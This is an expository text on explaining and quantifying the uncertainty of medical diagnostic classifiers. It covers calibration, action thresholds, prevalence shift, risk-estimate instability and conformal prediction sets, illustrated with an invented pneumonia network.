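A guarantee about the network is still useful, especially when the question is about the network itself. If the doctor suspects a faulty thermometer, the rule "opacity and marker" shows that a new temperature reading could not change the output, although it could change the probability. Auditors can benefit even more. If a solver proved that the letter printed by a portable X-ray machine was sufficient by itself for the output "pneumonia", that would establish a serious flaw in the network, and auditors would not have to wonder whether their samples were representative.

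### Would more realistic cases help?

One reply is that these weaknesses come from unrealistic cases. Anchors could draw its samples from real patients, and a solver could ignore combinations of findings that never occur. Such limits are called domain constraints. In the invented example, suppose medical knowledge established that an opacity always comes with a raised marker, a fever or both. Then "opacity" alone would be sufficient, and the explanation would be shorter and closer to real practice.

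This repairs part of the problem by removing impossible patients, such as a newborn who weighs 70 kg, and by making an anchor's precision more relevant to the people a hospital treats. But somebody has to supply the constraints, and few combinations in medicine are truly impossible. If a patient with only an opacity arrived, the rule would predict "pneumonia" and the network would output "no pneumonia". The proof would still be valid for the cases it covered, which would not include this one. Samples from real patients have a similar weakness, because they describe last year's patients at one hospital.

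A compromise is to accept rules that hold for most cases. Bassan and colleagues mention several approaches that relax the definition of sufficiency. One is the probabilistic abductive explanation, a minimal set of findings that keeps the output the same with at least a chosen probability. With a threshold of 85%, "opacity" would qualify for the invented patients, where its precision is 89%, but not under coin flips, where it is 75%. Relaxed explanations are shorter, but they again depend on the choice of cases, a dependence the proof had removed.

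Testing a rule on more realistic cases cannot remove the difference between the network's output and whether the patient has the disease. The figures for "opacity and marker" in the first table already come from the hospital's own 1,000 patients, with no artificial samples or impossible combinations. The rule's precision is 100%, but only 80% of the patients who meet it have pneumonia.

A hospital could instead print beside each rule the share of patients meeting it who turn out to have the disease. That share, 80% in the example, would be far more useful to a doctor than the 100%, but it would come from follow-up records, and calculating it would require neither Anchors nor a solver. It would also average together patients with and without a fever. For patients with all three findings, the share is 85%, which the invented network's well-calibrated probability already shows.

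## Probabilities, margins and calibration

The invented network's probabilities match the frequency of pneumonia by design, but somebody has to check whether a real network's do. Even probabilities that pass can mislead a doctor who compares them with the wrong threshold or uses them in a different hospital.

### Four measures of certainty

A display of "certainty" might show the network's raw score, its probability, the gap between its top two diagnoses or the distance to its decision boundary. A patient can be borderline on one of these measures but not on another.

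A raw score has no fixed scale. Networks that choose between several diagnoses compute one score for each and usually convert the scores with the softmax function,

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / (exp(z(1)) + ... + exp(z(K)))

which makes the K probabilities add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but so do scores of 12, 11 and 10. A score of 2 therefore means nothing without the other scores.

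The gap between the probabilities of the top two diagnoses adds information that the top probability lacks. Suppose a model gives two patients each a 0.40 probability of pneumonia. It gives the first patient 0.35 for a blood clot in the lung and 0.25 for heart failure, a gap of 0.05. It gives the second patient 0.10 for each of six other diagnoses, a gap of 0.30. Only the first patient has a single strong rival diagnosis that a doctor could test for next.

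The distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change in the patient's data that would change the output, which is the change given in a counterfactual explanation. In the invented network, removing the opacity changes the output for a patient with all three findings, and removing the fever changes it for a patient with an opacity and a fever. Both patients are one finding away from the boundary, although p is 0.85 for the first and 0.56 for the second. For measurements, the distance depends on the units, so a temperature in Fahrenheit lies 1.8 times as far from a cut-off as the same temperature in Celsius.

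Some measures of confidence are not probabilities. In *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020) object that softmax outputs are hard to explain and can jump after small changes in the input. They propose basing confidence on similar past cases instead. In their simplest version, confidence is the share of those cases that support the advice minus the share that contradict it. If eight of ten similar cases support a diagnosis and two contradict it, the display would show 0.6, which a doctor could easily misread as a 60% chance that the diagnosis is right.

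The rest of this section uses the predicted probability and its margin, which is the distance from that probability to the threshold at which the decision would change. The margin is only as good as the probability and threshold used to calculate it.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

A diagnostic classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies:

P(disease, given a predicted probability of p) = p

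To check this, researchers take patients whose diagnoses they know and who played no part in training. They group these patients by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with the share who are ill. A calibration plot shows the prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error summarises the plot in one number:

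ECE = sum over groups of (patients in group / all patients) × |observed share - average prediction|

Suppose a second network doubles every score of the invented one. It assigns the same labels, because doubling a score never changes its sign. But patients with all three findings get a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.85, and patients with only an opacity get 0.18 instead of 0.32. The second network is overconfident in both directions, and its ECE is about 9.5 percentage points.

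Real networks often have this fault. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found calibration errors of typically 4 to 10 percentage points in networks that classified photographs and texts. Larger networks tended to be worse calibrated. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, training can still reduce the error it is designed to minimise by pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

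Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides every score by a single number T before converting the scores to probabilities. Developers choose the T whose probabilities best fit the known diagnoses of a separate group of patients. For the overconfident invented network, T = 2 restores the original probabilities exactly. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, on photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method cannot change which diagnosis has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls it arguably the most common calibration method.

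However, temperature scaling cannot change a score of zero, so it would not correct the 0.5 that a perfectly trained version of CheXNet gives an image of average risk. Platt scaling, which replaces z with az + b, can correct this because b shifts every score. Isotonic regression is more flexible than either. It sorts the patients by score and fits a staircase that never goes down, where the height of each step is the share of patients on that step who are ill.

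### Four levels, from the average to the individual

"Well calibrated" can mean several things. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What has to match | The overconfident invented network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction and the overall share who are ill | Nearly passes: 31.8% against 34.5% |
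| Weak | Also the spread of the predictions, which should be neither too extreme nor too moderate | Fails: its scores are twice as large as they should be |
| Moderate | The prediction and the observed share in every group with the same prediction | Fails: 97% against 85% in one group |
| Strong | The prediction and the observed share for every combination of inputs | Fails |

Researchers test the weak level with a calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and the overconfident network's slope is 0.5. Testing the moderate level requires more data, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. They regard the strong level as utopian.

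The original invented network is calibrated at all four levels, but only with respect to its three inputs. Suppose half of the 100 patients with an opacity and a fever are elderly, and 80% of the elderly patients have pneumonia, compared with 32% of the younger ones. The average is still 56%, so p = 0.56 remains perfectly calibrated, although it fits neither group and doesn't take into account the patient's age, which a doctor can see.

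### Where the action threshold comes from

A probability does not determine what to do until somebody weighs the consequences. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the classic derivation by Pauker and Kassirer. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the harm of treating one who does not, both compared with no treatment. Treating a patient whose probability of disease is p brings an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 - p)H. Treatment is worthwhile when

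pB > (1 - p)H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose that for pneumonia H is 1 and B is 4, since an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does less damage than an untreated infection. The threshold is then 1/5, or 0.20.

The invented patient with only an opacity has p = 0.32. Treating 100 such patients would bring 32 × 4 = 128 units of benefit and 68 units of harm, so the doctor should treat, even though the network outputs "no pneumonia". The network's threshold of 0.5 would be right only if the harm H and the benefit B were equal. Across all 1,000 patients, treating everyone with p above 0.20 yields a net benefit of 975 units, compared with 845 from treating only those the network labels "pneumonia".

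A margin measured from 0.5 can therefore mislead:

| Findings | p | Network's output | Margin from 0.5 | Margin from 0.20 | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | pneumonia | 0.35 above | 0.65 above | treat |
| Opacity and fever | 0.56 | pneumonia | 0.06 above | 0.36 above | treat |
| Opacity only | 0.32 | no pneumonia | 0.18 below | 0.12 above | treat |
| Marker only | 0.22 | no pneumonia | 0.28 below | 0.02 above | treat, but only just |
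| Fever only | 0.15 | no pneumonia | 0.35 below | 0.05 below | do not treat |

The patient with only a raised marker is the borderline case for the treatment decision, although measuring the margin from 0.5 makes that patient look safely negative and the patient with an opacity and a fever look borderline.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) uses the real example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It puts the risk of death or severe illness at 95% for a missed cancer and 15% for a detected one, so detection lowers that risk by 80 percentage points. Unnecessary surgery carries a 5% risk of serious complications. The threshold is the harm of unnecessary surgery divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of detection, which is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold, the model detects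 98% of cancers and correctly clears 61% of benign tumours. At a threshold of 50%, it would detect only 76% of cancers but correctly clear 90% of benign tumours.

H and B can differ between patients, and reliable figures for them are rare. If a patient with only an opacity had a history of bad reactions to antibiotics, H might be 2 instead of 1. The threshold would rise to 2/6, or 0.33, and p = 0.32 would fall just below it. A harmless further test also justifies a lower threshold than surgery does. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the formula assumes no further test is available, and that it counts the same events twice when the disease is itself the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as another blood clot.

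Calibration is essential when a doctor uses an action threshold. The overconfident invented network gives a pneumonia probability of 0.18 to patients with only an opacity and 0.08 to those with only a raised marker. Its labels match the original network's, but a doctor using the 0.20 threshold would leave both groups untreated, including 35 people with pneumonia.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar problem with two models of heart disease risk, tested on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with c-statistics of 0.771 and 0.776. The c-statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease has a higher estimated risk than one who does not. But the model with the slightly higher c-statistic overestimated risk. With a threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the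 well-calibrated model.

### The same probability for everyone

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling patients apart. A program that gave all 1,000 invented patients a probability of 34.5% would have an ECE of zero, because 345 of them are ill. But its c-statistic would be 0.5, the same as guessing, compared with 0.85 for the invented network.

This program would also lead to worse decisions. Since 34.5% is above the action threshold, a doctor relying on it would treat everyone, for a net benefit of 725 units instead of 975. A hospital therefore needs evidence of both a model's calibration and how well it separates ill from healthy patients.

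### A clinic where pneumonia is less common

Calibration depends on both the model and the patients it is used on. Suppose a clinic starts using the invented network, but 10% of its patients have pneumonia, not 34.5%. Suppose also that the findings are as common as before among ill patients and among healthy ones.

Of the original patients, 136 of the 345 who were ill (39%) and 24 of the 655 who were healthy (3.7%) had all three findings. At the same rates, among 1,000 patients at the new clinic, about 39 of the 100 ill patients and 33 of the 900 healthy ones would have all three. The chance of pneumonia for such a patient is therefore 39 out of 72, or about 54%, but the network still outputs 0.85.

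The general correction uses odds, which are p/(1 - p):

new odds = old odds × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

Here it multiplies all odds by about 0.21. The probability for a patient with only an opacity falls from 32% to about 9%, below the action threshold. The network's output for this patient is the same at both clinics, but the better decision changes from treating to not treating.

Clinicians could not detect this from a proven rule, because the precision of "opacity and marker" stays at 100% while the share of patients meeting the rule who have pneumonia drops from 80% to 46%.

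*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that changes in how common a disease is worsened calibration, led to poor decision rules and made reported performance misleading. It recommends estimating the local frequency of the disease, recalibrating the model and then setting the decision rule again.

The odds correction works only if the findings have the same distribution as before within the ill and healthy groups. An example from Van Calster and colleagues shows that this assumption can fail. Researchers developed a model for coronary artery disease at 18 centres, where 31% of patients had the disease, and others tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Correcting only for the higher frequency would have raised the estimates, but the model already overestimated risk in Innsbruck. Its estimates were also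 too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. The hospital needed outcome data from its own patients to discover these errors.

### One patient, many models

An individual's estimate also depends on which patients happened to be in the training data. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, measured this with records of 40,830 people who had had heart attacks, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They built a logistic regression model from the full data and another from a random 500 patients, and tested both by bootstrapping:

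1. Draw patients at random from the model's own data, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Build a new model from this sample in exactly the same way.
3. Use it to estimate the risk of every original patient.
4. Repeat the process hundreds of times and compare each patient's estimates.

New models built from the full data gave estimates between 0.15 and 0.25 for a patient whose original estimate was 0.20. When the models were built from only 500 patients, the estimates for such a patient ranged from about 0 to 0.8. Yet 95% of these small-sample models had c-statistics between 0.77 and 0.82, so they performed nearly equally well by the usual measure. If doctors acted at a threshold of 0.10, some patients with an original estimate of 0.20 would have a 15% to 20% chance of falling below it in a different model.

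The problem also affects random forests. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, built a random forest with standard settings from 752 of the same patients. Patients with an estimate of 0.10 from the original forest received estimates from 0 to 0.5 from the rebuilt forests. Restricting the depth of the trees reduced the average difference between original and rebuilt estimates from 0.047 to 0.019.

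Recalibration can make individual estimates unstable again. When Riley and Collins set aside 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate the restricted forest, the average difference rose to 0.045, mainly because fewer patients were left to build it. A small hospital that recalibrates a model on a few hundred records may therefore improve calibration on average while making individual estimates less reliable.

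Larger samples make a model's risk estimates for an individual more stable, but only slowly. In a simulation, Riley and Collins compared estimates for one person whose true risk was 0.5. Models built from 100 people gave estimates from 0.14 to 0.85. With 5,000 people, the estimates still varied by about 0.1 either way.

### Showing the uncertainty

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that models should come with a measure of how uncertain their risk estimates are. They suggest a 95% interval, a plot of the full distribution of estimates, or the share of the distribution on each side of the action threshold. In one example, a model built from 500 patients estimates a heart attack patient's risk of death at 0.24, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.58. They conclude that such a model could not guide decisions for some patients.

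Allowing for uncertainty can also change the best single estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation gives a risk of 0.051, which favours a biopsy, but the average over the uncertainty distribution for his risk is 0.047, which is below his threshold.

If a doctor has to decide immediately, only the average probability matters, because the expected benefit and harm of treatment both change in proportion to the probability. An average of 0.32 leads to the same decision whether the interval is 0.30 to 0.34 or 0.10 to 0.60. The interval becomes useful when the doctor can wait, repeat a test or set the model aside. A wide interval that spans the treatment threshold is a reason to get more information first.

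Bootstrapping a large network takes a lot of computation because the network has to be trained hundreds of times, and a hospital cannot do it at all with a closed product. The hospital can still use data from its own patients to draw a calibration curve with a confidence band. In a breast cancer example, patients with an estimated 0.8 risk of recurrence had an actual risk somewhere between 0.78 and 1.00. For patients with an estimate of 0.2, the band ran from about 0.25 to 0.45, so the estimate was probably too low. These bands apply to all patients with the same estimate and don't account for differences between those patients.

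Neither method detects an error that all the models share. If every version learns from records that miss the same cases of pneumonia, their estimates can agree closely and still be wrong. Riley and colleagues also advise against showing uncertainty to every patient by default, because some would find it confusing or distressing.

### Rules that carry a probability

Calibrated Explanations, a method from Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, combines rules with probability intervals. It uses Venn-Abers prediction, which *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced and which belongs to the same family as the conformal methods behind prediction sets. The procedure needs a set of calibration patients with known diagnoses:

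1. Add the new patient to the calibration set as if healthy, fit an isotonic regression and read off the new patient's probability, p0.
2. Do the same as if the new patient were ill, which gives a higher probability, p1.
3. Report the interval from p0 to p1. If a single number is necessary, use p1/(1 - p0 + p1).

Suppose the 1,000 invented patients are the calibration set and the new patient has only an opacity. Of the 40 earlier patients with only an opacity, 13 had pneumonia. Counting the new patient as healthy gives 13/41, or 0.317, and counting them as ill gives 14/41, or 0.341. These are the ends of the interval. With only four earlier patients, one of them ill, the interval would widen to 0.20 to 0.40, if neighbouring groups did not affect the fit. The single estimate is 0.33 in both cases.

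Calibrated Explanations then changes one finding at a time and repeats the calculation. The weight of a finding is the patient's calibrated probability minus the average probability after the change. For an invented patient with an opacity, a fever and a normal marker, the rules would be roughly:

- opacity present: +0.41
- fever present: +0.24
- marker normal: -0.29

A counterfactual version gives the new probability directly, such as "if the marker were raised, 0.85", with its own interval. For a measurement such as blood glucose, the method sets a cut-off and tries several typical values on the other side of it. In Löfström and colleagues' diabetes example, a patient has a probability of about 0.6, and the rule "glucose above 106.5" contributes 0.11 towards diabetes. The interval for blood pressure's contribution includes zero, so it is unclear whether blood pressure affects the estimate.

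Each rule here, unlike an anchor or an abductive explanation, has only one condition and a weight that applies to one patient. Fever adds 0.24 for one patient but only 0.09 for another who has no other findings, although "Fever present: +0.24" looks like a general rule.

Löfström and colleagues tested the method on 25 datasets with two kinds of tree-based model. Repeated runs on the same model gave practically identical explanations. When they drew new training and calibration data each time, the weight of the most important finding had an average variance of 0.012 to 0.015, about the same as the variance of the models' own probabilities. They consider this fairly robust. But on the diabetes data, the figures correspond to a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13, slightly more than the glucose weight of 0.11 in their example, so a doctor should not rely much on a weight of that size.

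### What the interval covers

The guarantee is that the end of the interval matching the patient's true condition, p1 if the patient is ill and p0 if healthy, is calibrated. *Venn-Abers Predictors* assumes that all patients come independently from the same distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the guarantee under a slightly weaker condition, that the order of the patients carries no information. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) points out that nobody can know which end matches when the prediction is made, and that the interval is often too narrow to guarantee even approximate calibration in the ordinary sense.

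*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the interval as guaranteed to contain the true probability, and Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024) write in *Fast Calibrated Explanations* that it must do so. A doctor would naturally take "the true probability" to mean the chance of disease for a patient with these particular findings, but the interval is not guaranteed to contain that value.

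The program that gives all patients the same score is a counterexample. Its Venn-Abers interval for a new patient runs from 345/1,001 to 346/1,001, or 34.5% to 34.6%. The guarantee holds and the interval is extremely narrow, but a patient with all three findings has an 85% chance of pneumonia.

The interval's width mainly reflects how many calibration patients had similar scores. According to *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024), the interval shrinks towards a single point as the calibration set grows, so its width does not show how much patients with the same score differ from one another. The interval would not reflect a change of clinic either. With the original calibration set, the interval for a patient with all three findings would stay narrow and close to 0.85 at the clinic where the true figure is 54%.

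The guarantee is weaker still for the individual rules. It applies to real patients drawn in the same way as the calibration patients, but the method calculates weights and counterfactual probabilities from altered versions of a patient, which may combine findings that never occur together. The method also treats the patient's own probability as exact, so the interval for a weight includes only the uncertainty about the altered versions.

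A simpler design attaches the interval to a rule that covers a whole group. *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023) does this for machine maintenance, using a decision tree in which every path ends in a Venn-Abers interval. A medical equivalent might be "Of patients with an opacity and either a raised marker or a fever, 72.6% to 72.9% have pneumonia". The interval still describes an average for a mixed group, and the rule would need fresh calibration data at a new clinic.

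When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the interval also does not show how probable each of the others is. *Calibrated Explanations for Multi-class* (Löfström, Löfström and Johansson, 2024) extends the method to such cases by comparing the most probable diagnosis with all the others combined. A doctor might learn that pneumonia has a probability of 0.38 to 0.42, but not whether the remaining 0.6 or so belongs mostly to a blood clot or is spread over six minor conditions.

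## Prediction sets and their coverage guarantee

A prediction set is a list of diagnoses built to contain the true one a stated percentage of the time, such as 90%. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. An ordinary classifier might output "B", whereas a prediction set might be "B or D", so the doctor can use further tests to distinguish the two. The usual way to build such sets is conformal prediction, which Gammerman, Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

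### From 99 past patients to a list

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and a separate set of calibration patients with known diagnoses. Suppose there are 99 of them and the target is 90%:

1. Run the network on each calibration patient and note the probability it gives to the true diagnosis. The patient's score is 1 minus that probability, so a high score means the network did badly.
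2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the target by the number of calibration patients plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15.

If the network gives a new patient 0.46 for pneumonia, 0.27 for a blood clot in the lung, 0.17 for heart failure and 0.10 for bronchitis, the prediction set contains the first three. For a patient with 0.93 for pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia.

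The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 0.9

The coverage guarantee requires only that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is enough. The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, though it is still unknown. That score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list.

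This argument holds even if the network is inaccurate or its probabilities are uncalibrated, but a poor network produces longer lists. With very few calibration patients, the lists become useless. With eight, for example, step 3 would use the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the method must list every diagnosis.

### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee describes how the procedure performs over many patients, but it is easy to misread as a probability for one patient. Bellotti and Zhao themselves write that their patient has B or D "with 95% probability". Hullman and colleagues found the same mistake in applied papers that call prediction sets "personalized".

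Set coverage is the share of patients whose prediction set contains the true diagnosis. For the invented pneumonia network, with its 1,000 patients as the calibration set and a 90% coverage target, the cut-off is 0.68, so a set includes any answer with a probability of at least 0.32.

| Findings | Patients | p | Prediction set | Set coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 160 | 0.85 | pneumonia | 85% |
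| Any two, or opacity only | 280 | 0.32 to 0.68 | pneumonia or no pneumonia | 100% |
| Marker only | 100 | 0.22 | no pneumonia | 78% |
| Fever only | 160 | 0.15 | no pneumonia | 85% |
| None | 300 | 0.06 | no pneumonia | 94% |

The prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 91.2% of patients overall, which meets the coverage guarantee. But coverage is 78% for patients whose only finding is a raised marker. Their set excludes pneumonia, even though its probability of 0.22 is just above the action threshold of 0.20. Coverage also differs by diagnosis, at 96% for healthy patients but only 81% for those with pneumonia.

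The 280 sets that contain both answers are always right but don't help the doctor choose between them. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, regard this as a general weakness of prediction sets when there are only two possible answers. They also warn against treating single-answer sets as especially safe, because the guarantee does not apply to them separately. In the invented example, all 88 errors occur among the 720 patients with single-answer sets, so those sets are right only 87.8% of the time.

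The imbalance can be much worse. If 900 of 1,000 patients have common diseases and 100 have rare ones, a method can reach 90% coverage by including the correct diagnosis for every common case and for none of the rare ones. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder imbalance in a collection of skin images with seven diagnoses. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma and the other five conditions, whereas a dermatologist would want higher coverage for those six than for moles.

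### Why no method can cover every patient equally

The stronger guarantee that a patient might expect is called conditional coverage:

P(the set contains the true diagnosis, given this patient's data) ≥ 0.9, for practically every patient

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower blood pressure. The doctor's predictions could be right 95% of the time on average but wrong for every patient under 25, provided they are right often enough for older patients.

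Work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman shows that if a method guarantees conditional coverage without any assumptions about the data, and patients' measurements vary continuously, its prediction intervals must have infinite average length for almost every patient. This is because no earlier patient had exactly the same measurements as the new one, and without assumptions, the link between measurements and outcome could change abruptly at those values. Data from earlier patients therefore cannot guarantee anything about the new patient's outcome. For diagnoses, the counterpart of an infinite interval is a list of nearly every disease the network can output.

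The result does not rule out conditional coverage for the invented network, which has only eight combinations of findings, so a hospital could calibrate each one separately. Separate calibration soon becomes impractical as findings are added, and it is impossible for X-rays.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. One way to reach it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The sets would then miss 0.5% of all patients, and even if those patients all fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. But a 99.5% target makes the sets far too large. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better, so anyone who wants useful sets has to decide in advance which subgroups the guarantee should cover.

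### Separate cut-offs for chosen groups

The simplest way to protect a group is to give it its own cut-off, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The groups can be age bands, hospitals or the diagnoses themselves. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes the version for diagnoses, which calculates the cut-off for pneumonia only from calibration patients who had pneumonia, and the cut-off for "no pneumonia" only from those who did not. The 90% guarantee then holds separately for each true diagnosis.

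For the invented network, this raises set coverage among patients with pneumonia from 81% to 95%. The patient with only a raised marker now gets both answers instead of a false all-clear. But the number of patients who get both answers rises from 280 to 480.

Mondrian prediction works only for groups that do not overlap. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups, such as women and people over 65. Guarantees for these two groups do not extend to women over 65 as a group unless somebody adds them as a third group.

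Rare diseases cause the most trouble. With a 90% target and fewer than nine calibration cases, a disease has no usable cut-off and goes on every patient's list. Researchers have tried several compromises:

- *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) pools diagnoses whose scores are distributed similarly. But *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) points out that diagnoses too rare to assign to a pool effectively get the ordinary shared cut-off.
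- *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees the average of the coverage rates for all diagnoses, with each diagnosis counting equally. With ten diagnoses, this could still mean 100% for nine and zero for the tenth.
- *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) gives a cut-off even to diagnoses with no calibration cases, but keeps only the overall guarantee.

Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, grouped cases by the network's behaviour rather than by patient characteristics. They found that ordinary prediction sets miss the true answer most often when the network is confident and wrong. Their method therefore adjusts the cut-off using the network's confidence and a "trust score", which is the distance from the new case to the nearest training case with a different label, divided by the distance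 to the nearest one with the predicted label. On photographs of skin conditions, the method improved coverage across skin types without using skin type as an input.

### Small calibration sets and new hospitals

The guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, which makes it attractive in medicine, where labelled cases are scarce. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that the 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. A hospital normally draws one set and uses it for years, so its own coverage may differ from 90%.

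The coverage guarantee was tested on images of nine types of colon tissue, using many calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200 images. Average coverage met the 90% target at every size, but 19% of the 10-image sets gave coverage below 85%. Coverage that low disappeared only with 200 images.

A short calculation gives almost the same figure. With 10 calibration patients, the cut-off is the highest of the 10 scores. Coverage falls below 85% only if all 10 scores are in the lowest 85% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.85^10, or about 20%. A similar calculation for the 99 patients in the earlier example gives about 6%.

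*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives a simple proof of a more general bound. With n calibration patients, the chance that coverage falls more than g below the target is at most exp(-2ng²). For a 90% target, a hospital would need about 600 patients to be 95% sure of at least 85% coverage. This figure is cautious, since the chance of coverage below 85% was only 6% with 99 patients, but the bound applies to any network.

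A large calibration set does not guarantee the target coverage if its patients differ from those being diagnosed. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours on tissue slides from three clinics and tested them on slides from two others, where coverage fell below the target. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it.

A change in how common a disease is can also lower coverage. Suppose the invented network is used with its single cut-off on a ward where 80% of patients have pneumonia, and each finding is as common as before among patients with pneumonia and among those without it. Coverage would fall from 91% to 84%. Using a separate cut-off for each diagnosis would prevent this, because the guarantees would not depend on how common the diagnoses are.

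### How to act on a list

A doctor can compare a calibrated probability with an action threshold. But Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use a prediction set, even a valid one, is not fully defined, because the set does not show how likely each diagnosis in it is.

In one of their examples, someone initially gives three possibilities, A, B and C, chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then sees the 95% set "B or C". If these were diseases, doctors could respond in several ways:

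- One keeps the initial proportions but gives the listed diseases 95% between them, which makes B 63% likely, C 32% and A 5%.
- Another drops A and treats B and C as equally likely.
- A third only checks whether a diagnosis already in mind is on the list.
- A fourth prepares for the worst disease listed.

The coverage guarantee gives no reason to prefer any of these four over the others. A doctor who knew how often each disease had occurred with each possible list could do better than all four, but only by relying on those frequencies instead of the guarantee. Prediction sets may still be useful, and Hullman and colleagues accept that a list may prompt a doctor to consider more possibilities.

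Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that a decision-maker who wants the best result that can be promised with, say, 90% probability needs only a well-designed prediction set and a simple rule. The rule is to find each action's worst result over the diagnoses in the set, then choose the action whose worst result is best.

Their example uses chest X-rays and a table that values each action from 0 to 10. For pneumonia, the values are 10 for antibiotics, 3 for quarantine, 7 for further testing and 0 for no action. For COVID-19, they are 3, 10, 8 and 0. If the list is "pneumonia or COVID-19", the lowest values are 3 for antibiotics, 3 for quarantine, 7 for testing and 0 for no action, so the rule selects testing.

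In their experiment, choosing the action with the best average value led to no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. Their method reduced this to under 10% while lowering the average value by less than 5%. The 60% figure is probably due largely to the particular network, since a later study with a different one found far fewer such errors.

This rule ignores every disease that is not on the list. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore add a term for those diseases:

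loss = worst loss on the list + a × (worst loss off the list - worst loss on the list)

Here a is the share of patients whose sets may miss the true diagnosis, such as 0.1. The second term counts only if it is positive. The doctor chooses the action with the smallest result.

The invented patient with only a raised marker has the set "no pneumonia". As before, the loss is 1 for needless treatment and 4 for untreated pneumonia. Not treating has a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and treating has a loss of 1, so both rules favour no treatment. If the loss for untreated pneumonia were 40, not treating would have a loss of 4 and Wang and Dobriban's rule would switch to treatment, but Kiyani and colleagues' rule, applied to the same set, would still favour no treatment.

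With the original costs, both rules give the wrong decision for this patient, because the chance of pneumonia is 22%, above the action threshold. Wang and Dobriban derive their rule by assuming that coverage holds for each patient, which would limit the chance of an unlisted disease to 10%. They acknowledge that coverage for each patient is generally impossible and rely on experiments to show that the rule still helps.

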